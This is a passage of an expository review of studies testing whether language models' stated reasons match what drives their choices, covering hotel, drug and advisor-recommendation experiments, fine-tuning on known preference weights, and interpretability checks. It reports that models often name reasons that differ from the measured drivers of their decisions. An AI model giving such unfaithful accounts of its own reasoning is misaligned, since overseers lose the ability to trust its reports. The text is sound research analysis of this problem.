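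Some studies compare stated reasons only with general weights. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models, including older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, choose among five hotels with randomised attributes and give a reason. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. The rank correlation between the reasons and these average effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. A model could get a high correlation by citing ratings and prices with about the right frequency, even if it cited them for the wrong hotels. The models also favoured the first hotel in the list but didn't name position as a reason, though the advantage was worth about $12 a night. Freedman and Toni's models could not report a preference for option A either, because the prompt told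 them to name one of the four attributes.

### How often the named attribute matched

The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the test pairs. Adding up the differences with equal weights predicted 69.2%, so the fitted weights capture something about how the models choose. The models were inconsistent, which left little room to do better. Two responses to the same pair, across versions and samples, agreed on the option only 73.3% of the time, so a rule that gives one answer per pair could match at most about 86% of choices.

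The named attribute matched the driver in 61.0% of responses. The table averages the three themes for each model.

| Model | Choice predicted, no thinking | Choice predicted, thinking | Attribute matched, no thinking | Attribute matched, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
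| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

In individual themes, attribute agreement ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without thinking on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with thinking on policy. Thinking raised agreement in every theme for the GPT-5 models and Qwen, and lowered it in every theme for Ministral. Ministral's drop is hard to interpret because the regression also became much worse at predicting its choices, so the fitted driver is less reliable.

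Part of the gap between the 61.0% of answers that name the driver and the 80.4% of choices that the regression predicts correctly comes from how the driver is defined, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models' choices are more orderly than their reasons. In the worked example, the regression gives drug B about a one-in-three chance of being chosen. If the model answers "B. Efficacy.", it has named the attribute that contributes most towards B, but the answer counts as a mismatch because the driver supports the predicted option, A. A model that only names attributes in favour of its own choice can't match the driver when the regression predicts the wrong option, so its match rate can't exceed 80.4%. If all the models did this, they matched the driver in about 76% of the cases where the prediction was right.

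An informed guess would also match the driver more often than the 25% expected from picking one of four attributes at random. Suppose each level is equally likely, and a model names a random attribute from those that favour its choice. In 24% of pairs, each option is better on exactly one attribute, so the model has only one to name. Guessing is hardest if the model always chooses the option with more attributes in its favour. Even then, it would match the driver about 59% of the time when the prediction was right, or 48% overall. The result of 61.0% is better than informed guessing, but not by a wide margin.

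Two control versions of the drugs theme replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named this attribute in only 0.2% to 0.3% of responses, and it was the driver in 1.1% to 1.6%. The low naming rate rules out random naming, but this is an easy test to pass because such attributes are obviously irrelevant to a drug's purpose. The low driver rate is more useful because it shows that the regression rarely identifies an attribute as the driver because of noise alone.

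### Removing the driver and the named attribute

When a language model names one attribute as its reason and the regression identifies another as the driver, the mismatch alone doesn't show which is right. To test this, Freedman and Toni reran the models after either removing an attribute from both options or setting it to medium in both. They used three combinations of model and theme, all with thinking disabled: GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen on policy and Ministral on software. For this test, they defined the driver using the option the model had chosen, and it differed from the named attribute in 314 cases.

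| Change to the options | Choice changed, driver | Choice changed, named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute dropped | 186 of 314 (59.2%) | 113 of 314 (36.0%) |
| Attribute equalised | 187 of 314 (59.6%) | 96 of 314 (30.6%) |

With both kinds of change, changing the attribute that the regression identified had a larger effect than changing the one the language model named. If the self-reports had been right and the regression wrong, the named attribute should have had the larger effect. The regression alone cannot produce this result, because the language model makes the new choices and the researchers had fitted the regression to other pairs. Equalising an attribute is the cleaner test because it leaves no gap in the description.

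The models were inconsistent, so some choices would have changed even if no attribute had been dropped. This random variation affects both columns and so is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but the named attribute's real effect could be well below 36.0%. The test also supports the driver only on average, since dropping it left the choice unchanged in 128 of the 314 cases. Those cases are not independent, because they include different versions of the same pairs. Dropping an attribute shows whether the choice depended on it, not whether that attribute alone would have been enough to produce the choice.

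### What remains of the objection

The regression adds up separate contributions from each attribute, but a model might, for example, reject any drug with low safety and compare efficacy only among the rest. Freedman and Toni therefore tried two more flexible models. The first gives one-level and two-level differences their own coefficients. The second estimates a separate probability for each combination of the four differences, and pulls these estimates towards those of the first where data are sparse. Attribute agreement hardly changed, at 60.9% and 60.5%, and in the three main themes the driver was the same as in the original regression in 96% and 93% of cases.

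This is reassuring about small departures from the additive form, but less so about rules such as the one for low safety. There are 464 possible combinations of differences that involve a trade-off, and the 400 training pairs, each shown in both orders, cover them fewer than twice on average. The second alternative must therefore depend heavily on the additive one. All three versions also treat a step from low to medium safety as equal to a step from medium to high, because they use only the differences. A stronger check would use models whose weights researchers had set through training, so they knew the right answer in advance.

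Near-ties are the other difficulty. If safety contributes 1.8 towards a choice and efficacy 1.7, it makes little sense to insist that safety was the reason. Freedman and Toni sorted responses by the gap between the two largest contributions towards the chosen option. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest, so many mismatches are close calls. Large gaps often occur when only one attribute favours the chosen option, and then almost any sensible answer is right. The 11.0% is therefore an error rate on easy cases, although those errors are hard to dismiss as close calls.

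The researchers also asked each model, in a fresh conversation without its earlier choice, to score how decisive each attribute difference was for the goal. The highest-scoring difference matched the driver in 61.3% of cases, almost exactly the same as the self-reports. This is close to the control that Nisbett and Wilson wanted for human judges, and it suggests that making the choice gave the models little extra insight into it. The self-reports did better when the driver was defined by the chosen option. In the quarter with the largest gaps, the scores disagreed with the driver 18.8% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the self-reports. This advantage could arise solely because a model that has just written "A" can look for an attribute on which A is better, whereas the scoring prompt did not show which option needed a reason.

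### Six attributes instead of four

In a further experiment, GPT-5-mini and Qwen, both run without thinking, chose a cyber-security plan for a hospital with a small IT team. The plans had six attributes, including threat reduction, deployment speed and continuity of service. The regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen's. The named attribute matched the driver in 64.4% of GPT-5-mini's responses and 56.0% of Qwen's.

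These figures are better evidence of a real mismatch than the headline comparison. Here the driver always supports the option the model chose, so a wrong prediction by the regression no longer guarantees a mismatch. Qwen is the clearest case, because the regression predicted its choices very well but its named reasons were wrong by this standard nearly half the time. However, with six attributes there are more wrong ones to name, and probably more near-ties.

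Equalising one attribute at a time changed 9% to 24% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 17% to 43% of its named attributes, with similar figures for Qwen. Freedman and Toni conclude that stated reasons are less stable than choices. Some of that difference is expected, because once both plans have the same level of threat reduction, it is no longer a sensible reason to prefer either, even if the choice stays the same. For Qwen, equalising continuity of service changed choices most often, but equalising threat reduction had the largest effect on its stated reasons.

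### "Superficial belief"

Freedman and Toni describe their results as evidence of "superficial belief". The term comes from superficialism, a philosophical view that Schwitzgebel (2025) defends in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. On this view, having a belief, like being an extravert, consists of a pattern of actual and potential reactions, whatever mechanism produces them. A model that reliably gives up some durability for more safety would have something like a belief that safety matters more for patients, even if nobody could find that belief stored in the network.

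Schwitzgebel's own version of the view includes conscious experience as well as behaviour. For machines that may lack experience, he proposes a weaker term, "belief" with an asterisk. To have a belief in this sense, a system must give consistent answers, draw the obvious inferences from them and stick to them unless new evidence appears. He thought that language models in early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. For example, ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favoured waffles over eggs and sometimes eggs over waffles. He thought the models came close for common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

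Freedman and Toni's models changed their choices in much the same way, which is why the researchers call the priorities probabilistic. Whether this counts against belief depends on whether belief requires stable answers or only a stable tendency. A model that chooses drug A two-thirds of the time gives unstable answers, but its tendency to prefer A may be stable. The high rate of correct predictions on new pairs is evidence of a stable tendency.

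The mismatch with named reasons is a harder problem for the superficialist reading than the paper acknowledges. Freedman and Toni write that the models have limited verbal access to what drives their decisions, which treats the belief and the report as separate. But for a superficialist, what a system says is part of the pattern that makes up the belief. If a model acts as though safety matters most but says that efficacy does, it has a mixed pattern rather than a clear belief that it misreports. Schwitzgebel treats such patterns as in-between cases of belief.

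Other philosophers ask for more than behaviour. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require a representation of truth inside the network that is accurate, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. They doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. Freedman and Toni accept that their evidence falls short of these four standards. No level of agreement in their experiments could have met them, because they did not examine the network's internal states. They claim only a weak form of belief, limited to artificial choices between two options, and do not show that the same priorities would appear if a model were advising a patient or comparing real drugs.

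## Advisor recommendations: changing a cited feature and keeping only that feature

Freedman and Toni had to fit a regression to hundreds of other choices to find what drove a single choice. A more direct method is to change each feature of each case and count how often the decision changes. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) used this method at the American bank BNY. They also ran the opposite test, keeping one feature and hiding the rest.

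Their main task was to match clients with financial advisors. They generated 100 synthetic clients with 18 features each, including financial goals, age, investible assets and how the client had heard about the service. Each time, a model read one client's profile and descriptions of the same 13 advisors. It recommended an advisor and cited, in order, the three client features that had most influenced the recommendation.

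The model had to pick these three features from a fixed list of names. When models used their own wording in an earlier comparison, 93% of the top-three positions changed on a second request, partly because paraphrases counted as changes. With fixed names, 24% still changed.

The study covers eight settings but only five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 therefore makes up half of every average. In a second task, the same models scored 100 synthetic prompts for risk from 1 to 5 and cited three kinds of risk as having most influenced the score.

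### Two scores for each feature

The *necessity score* is how often changing a feature changes the decision:

necessity(j) = (runs that recommend a different advisor after changing only j) / (valid runs)

The *sufficiency score* is how often the feature preserves the decision when the model sees no other client feature:

sufficiency(j) = (runs that recommend the original advisor after masking every feature except j) / (valid runs)

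Masking replaces a value with "[UNKNOWN]". The researchers ran each altered profile three times, so with three valid runs a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The necessity score is a single client's flip rate, calculated over repeated runs instead of many rows.

A feature can easily score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose a client with $8 million in investible assets and a net worth of $12 million wants to sell a business. The model recommends Ames, who handles business sales for wealthy clients. Brandt handles business sales for everyone else, and Cole specialises in retirement.

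| Feature | Result of changing it | Necessity | Result of keeping only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: sell a business | The goal becomes retirement, so the model picks Cole | 1 | The client's wealth is unknown, so the model picks Brandt | 0 |
| Investible assets: $8 million | Net worth still shows a wealthy client, so the model picks Ames | 0 | The model sees only wealth and picks Ames | 1 |

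If the model cites the goal first, that choice is correct for necessity but wrong for sufficiency. Assets score zero on necessity because other features carry the same information, just as deleting either salary or monthly pay can leave a loan decision unchanged because the other remains. The sufficiency score can detect such duplicated features.

The models had to give a single ranking after considering both whether the outcome would change if a feature were different (necessity) and whether the feature alone would determine the outcome (sufficiency). In the advisor task, the necessity and sufficiency orders of the cited features had a mean correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so one list often couldn't match both. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, warn that either criterion alone can give an incomplete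 picture of which features matter to a model.

The terms come from work on causation, where sufficiency has a slightly different meaning. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) define it as the probability that adding the cause would produce the outcome in cases that lack both. For the example above, a researcher would take clients with other goals who had been matched with other advisors, change their goal to selling a business, and count how many then got Ames. Masking everything else instead tests whether the goal determines the recommendation when the model has no other information. A goal might do so yet rarely outweigh the rest of a complete profile.

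### Rank correlations from three features

For each client, Pawar and colleagues calculated Spearman's rho between the order of the three cited features and the order of their scores. The table gives the averages for the advisor task.

| Model | Rho with necessity | Rho with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 |
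| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 |

If GPT-5.4 is counted once, using the average of its four settings, the necessity figure stays almost unchanged at 0.345, but the sufficiency figure falls to 0.304. Agreement was higher in the risk task, at 0.431 for necessity and 0.580 for sufficiency.

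An average rho of 0.35 is hard to picture because no single response can have that value. Three features have six possible orders. Without ties, rho is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped, −0.5 if the feature at one end has moved to the other, and −1 for a complete reversal. An average of 0.35 could mean that 35% of the rankings are perfect and the rest are random, in which case about 46% are exactly right, because one random order in six is also perfect. It could also mean that 85% of the rankings contain one swap between neighbours and 15% score −0.5, in which case none are exactly right.

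Ties make this worse. If two of the three features have the same score, the usual method of averaging tied ranks gives a rho of 0.87, 0 or −0.87. If all three have the same score, rho is undefined, and Pawar and colleagues leave the response out. This excludes some of the worst explanations, such as those citing three features that each have no effect on the recommendation, along with some good ones, where changing any of the three always changes the recommended advisor.

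Many responses could have been excluded. The three cited features had an average sufficiency score of about 0.26. If every score were 0 or 1 and the features were independent, all three would tie in roughly 42% of responses. The same calculation for necessity gives 27%. The researchers state that the number of responses behind each average varies by model, but don't give the numbers.

### The best of fifteen against the worst of three

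Rho covers only the features that the model cited, so it can't show whether the model left out a more influential one. To check for this, Pawar and colleagues compared each client's lowest-scoring cited feature with the highest-scoring uncited one. The uncited feature scored higher on necessity in 57.6% of responses and on sufficiency in 58.1%. In the risk task, where a prompt contained at most four kinds of risk, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%.

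The comparison is biased toward finding an omission because it sets the highest-scoring of the advisor task's 15 uncited features against the lowest-scoring of the three cited ones. Scores are based on three runs, so at least one of the 15 is likely to score high by chance.

Suppose a model cites exactly the right three features, and changing any one of them changes the recommended advisor 60% of the time, compared with 10% for each of the other 15. With three independent runs per feature, this test would still wrongly find an omission in about 37% of responses. The problem would be smaller if the runs were nearly identical, but the study doesn't show how similar they were.

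The test also makes poor citing hard to recognise. If every feature had a different score and the model cited three at random, only one of the 816 possible sets of three would avoid an omission, so the omission rate would be 99.9%. The measured 57.6% is much better than random citing, but it is impossible to tell how far it is from perfect citing.

The researchers count only strict differences, so a tie doesn't count as an omission. They also acknowledge that the advisor task gives uncited features more chances than the risk task does. They don't correct for picking the best of 15, and they don't estimate how many omissions would appear by chance. A simple correction would use one set of runs to find the highest-scoring uncited feature and a fresh set to compare it with the cited ones.

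A small pilot shows how much the result depends on the number of features compared. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked every available feature for 40 clients. The feature it ranked fourth had a higher necessity score than the one it ranked third in only 7.7% of responses. But in 55.0% of responses, at least one feature ranked below third had a higher necessity score than the lowest-scoring of the top three.

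The models' citations look more accurate when scores are averaged. The features cited first, second and third had mean necessity scores of 0.731, 0.583 and 0.482, and the highest-scoring uncited feature averaged 0.698. In a separate comparison, the three cited features averaged 0.584 for necessity and the three highest-scoring uncited features averaged 0.561. For sufficiency, the two sets were almost equal, at 0.264 and 0.261. The researchers again picked the uncited set by its scores, so even a slight lead for the cited set suggests that the citations partly reflected which features mattered.

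Choosing the right features and putting them in the right order seem to be different abilities. Opus 4.6 had fewer omissions than Sonnet 5 on both necessity (51% versus 64%) and sufficiency (52% versus 76%), but Sonnet 5's feature order matched the scores better.

### High agreement across clients, low agreement for each client

Pawar and colleagues found the study's strongest correlation when they pooled all the clients and compared how often the models cited each of the 18 features with that feature's average necessity and sufficiency scores. Citation frequency had a rank correlation of 0.903 with necessity and 0.808 with sufficiency.

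These figures could occur even if the explanations were wrong for most clients. Suppose that financial goals decide the recommendation for 60 clients and age decides it for 40. A model that cites goals for 60 clients and age for 40 cites each feature at the right frequency. If it assigns those citations at random, it will be right for about 52 clients. In the worst case, it cites goals for all 40 clients whose recommendation depended on age, and is right for only 20 clients.

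Some of the agreement across clients may also be easy to achieve. Few people would expect how a client heard about the service to matter as much as their financial goals, and correctly ranking such minor fields near the bottom raises the correlation. The prompt also told the models to base the recommendation on the advisor's practice focus, target generation, range of client assets and approach. Three of these correspond closely to the client's financial goals, age and investible assets, the features that the researchers single out as prominent in both the citations and the scores. Someone could therefore have named these features from the prompt alone, without seeing any recommendations.

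Nisbett and Wilson advised checking human judges for this kind of shared knowledge. The researchers did part of this check by comparing the models' citations with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two models' cited features was 0.676, and their agreement on the order of shared features was 0.873. The models may have cited similar features because they decided in similar ways, or because they had read the same instructions. A fuller check would compare each model's citations with the other models' necessity scores as well as its own.

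In the risk task, citation frequency was a worse guide, with correlations of 0.690 for necessity and 0.500 for sufficiency. The models cited jailbreak attempts (instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards) more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score. Because there are only eight kinds of risk, having one or two ranked out of place can lower these correlations a lot.

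### What to put in place of the original value

The necessity score depends on what replaces the feature. Pawar and colleagues mainly replaced it with an opposite value in the advisor task. For Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, they compared this with using "[UNKNOWN]" and found the following average necessity scores.

| Replacement | Cited first | Cited second | Cited third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite value | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
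| "[UNKNOWN]" | 0.531 | 0.335 | 0.254 |

Both methods put the scores in the same order, which supports using either to compare average ranks. This agreement doesn't show that the two methods rank an individual client's features in the same order.

Changing a feature to its opposite value tests whether a very different client would get a different advisor, but the researchers' rule doesn't always change the value much. It mirrors the scale, so a score of 9 out of 10 becomes 2, but a score of 5 becomes 6. In a list with an odd number of age bands, the middle band would stay the same. Features on which a client is average will therefore tend to have low necessity scores for that client, however much the model relies on them. For text, the rule picks the alternative that shares the fewest words with the original, which may not be the one most different in meaning.

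Replacing a value with "[UNKNOWN]" tests whether the model can reach the same recommendation without the information. The result depends partly on how the model treats a gap in a form. It might infer net worth from investible assets, or favour an advisor who suits clients with incomplete plans. The researchers therefore preferred opposite values.

Replacing a feature's value with a similar one, such as the next age band, tests whether the recommendation is close to changing. In a separate comparison, the feature cited first had a mean necessity score of 0.573 with opposite values and 0.412 with similar ones. A small change to that feature therefore changed the recommended advisor about 41% of the time. Either the choice between two advisors was close for many clients, or the model often changed its recommendation for reasons unrelated to the feature.

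Running each unchanged profile several times would have distinguished these explanations, but Pawar and colleagues don't report how often the advisor changed when the profile didn't. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, but this doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at that setting. Different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different recommendation, so neither figure shows how often the advisor would have changed for an unchanged profile. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests in general for overlooking this kind of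 variation.

The choice of replacement matters even more for sufficiency. The researchers avoided "[UNKNOWN]" in the main necessity test because one missing value might affect the recommendation, but their sufficiency test uses it for 17 features at once. They also didn't test a profile with all 18 features masked. If the model recommends Ames for a blank profile, any feature of a client originally matched with Ames, including how the client heard about the service, could get a high sufficiency score.

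Filling the other 17 features with values from real clients would be a different test and could give a different answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that if the output can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. They propose asking the model itself to write alternative inputs that fit its explanation, then checking whether its outputs stay the same. With this method, they still found that the explanations were generally insufficient.

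Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in tables. In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, they compared SHAP rankings with sufficiency scores for a conventional classifier. On heart-disease records, the average Kendall correlation for the same classifier was 0.62 when SHAP used only comparison rows classified differently from the patient, and 0.21 when it used only rows classified the same way.

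### Reasoning effort in GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 left out fewer influential features at higher reasoning effort. In the advisor task, the share of responses that omitted an influential feature, as measured by sufficiency, was 76% without reasoning, 60% at low effort, 48% at medium and 40% at high. In the risk task, this share fell from 25% to 3%. With 100 clients, the drop from 76% to 40% is too large to be chance, but the drop from 48% to 40% could be.

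The order of the cited features improved less steadily. Its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 without reasoning to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort. Its correlation with sufficiency rose at low effort and then stayed about the same.

Reasoning may help by giving the model room to work through the two questions in the prompt before it answers. It can also change the recommendations as well as the citations, and therefore the scores that the citations have to match. GPT-5.4 cited much the same features at all four settings, with an average overlap of 0.827 between settings and an agreement on order of 0.936. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model's decisions moving closer to what it was already citing. Scoring the no-reasoning citations against the high-effort decisions would test this. The researchers also tried four prompts that made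 the models check their explanations, for example by criticising and revising them, and found no consistent improvement in agreement with necessity.

The reported temperature of zero is also doubtful for four of the eight settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning effort is "none", and a request that includes one at any other level returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* describes a similar restriction for that model. The interface that the researchers used for all the models may have dropped the parameter without warning. If it did, GPT-5.4 ran at temperature zero only without reasoning, so the comparison between effort levels also reflects a difference in randomness.

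## Models trained to decide by known weights

When a self-reported ranking disagrees with a deletion test or a fitted regression, the ranking or the measurement could be wrong, because nobody knows how an ordinary model weighs the columns. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing the weights themselves and training a model to decide by them. If they choose the weights at random, the model also can't guess them from common knowledge about loans or drugs.

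Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators, while others chose loans or vacations. The two options always differed on the same five numerical attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher score:

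score = Σ weight × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose a character choosing loans has a weight of +70 for interest rate, which ranges from 0% to 20%, and −40 for length, which ranges from 1 to 11 years. Loan A charges 12% over seven years and loan B charges 8% over four. Relative to B, A gains 70 × 4/20 = 14 points for its higher rate and loses 40 × 3/10 = 12 for its greater length. If the other three attributes are equal, the character picks A by two points. Few real borrowers would want a higher interest rate, so this character's weights would be hard to guess from common sense.

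The researchers trained both models further (fine-tuned them) on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in total. The examples contained the options and the character's pick, but not the weights.

### Reports compared with learned weights

A model might not learn the intended weights exactly, so Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The resulting *learned weights* correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then judged the self-reports against the learned weights rather than the intended ones, since an accurate report should describe how the model actually decides.

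For each report, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving its choice. They averaged ten such reports for each character. Every choice and every report came from a separate conversation, so the model could not work out its weights from its earlier answers.

| Reports compared with learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
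|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row compares the original models' answers to the same questions with the fine-tuned models' weights. Nisbett and Wilson wanted this control for human judges. Background knowledge alone gave almost no agreement, so the 0.54 and 0.50 must come from something the models acquired while learning to choose. No study of decisions that models weren't trained to make has ruled out common knowledge as clearly.

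These are Pearson correlations over 500 signed weights, and they can't be compared with the rank correlations in other studies. Much of the agreement could come from direction alone. If the learned weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reported "+100" or "−100" for every attribute, always with the right sign, would reach a correlation of 0.87. With the right sign on about 81% of attributes, it would reach 0.54. Its reports could show that a character likes high interest rates, but not whether interest rate matters more to that character than length. Plunkett and colleagues describe the reports as quantitative, but a correlation of this size doesn't show that the models could rank the five attributes by importance. Correlating the absolute values would test this directly.

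### Training on correct reports

In a second round of fine-tuning, the researchers gave the models correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlation rose to about 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Plunkett and colleagues cite as the best result for people. The correct reports gave the intended weights rather than the learned ones, because the learned weights probably still contained traces of the models' ordinary preferences and the researchers didn't want the models to improve by learning to report those traces.

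They also tested 100 new characters, each with a new kind of choice, whose preferences had never appeared in training. To choose a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, a model had to supply its own weights for what he would like. Training on correct reports raised the correlation for these untrained weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

The transfer is the most promising result for anyone who wants accurate reports from an ordinary model, but there is a more mundane explanation for part of it. The model was asked "how heavily" it had weighted each attribute, and the prompt didn't define a negative number. A model that prefers cheap cereal might report 80 for price, to mean that price matters a lot, when the scoring rule requires −80. About half the weights in the examples of correct reports were negative, so the examples would teach the model what the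 sign means. Its score would then rise even if it knew no more about its own decisions.

Common knowledge is a problem here too, because the models' preferences for new characters presumably reflect what people usually want. A fair control would compare one model's reports with the other model's choices.

### Two accounts of an accurate report

A model can report a trained-in weight correctly for two reasons. It may get the weight from the process that makes the choice, or it may repeat a separate record that the same training created, something like "Macbeth likes low ceilings", without using that process. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test which explanation is right. They write that their fine-tuning may have had the side-effect of "instilling a disposition to accurately report those weights" without introspection.

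Two members of the team, Morris and Plunkett (2025), later named this problem *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They give the example of a model trained to take risks. If it stopped taking risks but kept a stored belief that it is risk-seeking, it would still describe itself that way. The distinction matters in practice because a stored description can go out of date, and training can't supply one for every situation.

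Some evidence suggests that training on behaviour can change self-descriptions fairly directly. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B to answer prompts with randomly assigned words. The model then became better at predicting its own first word, although it had not been trained on that question. The researchers suggest that it had simply learned to associate the prompt with the word, and gave the same word when asked about itself.

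To separate the two accounts, a researcher would have to change only the weight that the model uses. Suppose training has given a character a weight of +70 for interest rate, and the researcher alters the network so that the model chooses as though the weight were −70. The model's reports should move to about −70 if they come from the process that makes the choice, and stay near +70 if they come from a separate record. More fine-tuning would not be a suitable way to make the change, because it could alter both the process and the record. Morris and Plunkett therefore argue that the quality of the test depends on how precisely the researcher can make the change.

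Nobody has published this experiment for a loan preference, but *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of it with much simpler quantities. The researchers trained small models to report internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron (one unit of the network) on a particular word. After ordinary training on correct answers, the reports closely matched the values that arose naturally. The researchers then replaced the value with a random one while the model was running. For neurons in the later layers, and words well before the question, the reports no longer tracked the value, because the models had learned to infer the usual value from the text.

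Adding replaced values to the training data largely fixed this, although the models still couldn't report neurons or layers missing from their training. The ordinary training that failed resembles Plunkett and colleagues' second round, which also rewarded correct reports regardless of how the model produced them. A high correlation after such training is weak evidence that GPT-4o's reports draw on its preferences, though the resemblance doesn't show that they bypass them.

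Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and agree that it leaves stored self-knowledge as a possible explanation. They use a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a model to have internal states that represent its other states, and they argue that accurate reports can't show that a model has such states.

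### Looking inside the network

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, whose networks they could examine and alter. Each character again had five signed weights, rescaled so that the largest in magnitude was 100 or −100, and the model made choices and gave reports in separate contexts. The researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the original network unchanged. They never trained the models on reports.

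The researchers measured how well the learned weights matched the intended ones ("decision performance") and how well the reports matched the learned weights ("faithfulness"). Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report its new preferences. The 4-billion and 8-billion models had negative faithfulness, which the researchers can't explain. With random weights, reports that carried no information about a model's preferences should score about zero. A clearly negative score means that the reports carry information about the preferences but tend to reverse it.

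In one run of the 32-billion model, accurate choices came well before accurate reports.

| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

This was the best of 15 training configurations, and the researchers picked it partly for its faithfulness, so it shows that accurate reports can emerge from training on choices alone, but not how often they do. Early in training, faithfulness also depended on whether the researchers let the model reason before answering. When they did, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, so the early version may have held the information without being able to report it immediately.

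#### Moving the preference to earlier layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters from successive layers and checked how well the choices still followed the intended weights. The version from step 3,000 responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the version from step 1,000. The researchers suggest that the network's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can use a preference only if the preference appears in an early enough layer.

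The researchers tested this idea by controlling which layers of a smaller model could store what it learned. When they trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it couldn't report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more accurate and its decision performance was still at least 0.75. Training only later layers left the faithfulness of its reports at zero or below, so having fewer adapters does not by itself explain the improvement. This is better evidence than the comparison between training steps because the researchers chose which layers to train.

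A check on Google's Gemma 4 partly supported the Qwen results. Only the 31-billion-parameter version combined accurate choices with accurate reports, and the faithful version examined also held its preferences in earlier layers. But accurate reports did not lag behind accurate choices as they had in Qwen.

#### Comparing the parts used for choices and reports

Next, the researchers asked whether choices and reports rely on the same parts of the network. They froze the versions from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained another small adapter on each for a single new character, which gave them 32 matched pairs. Both models in a pair chose accurately, but faithfulness was above 0.9 for the one built on the later version and below 0.3 for the one built on the earlier version.

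For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They compared the two sets of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. The most important layer for reports was layer 38 in both groups. For choices, it was layer 38 in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

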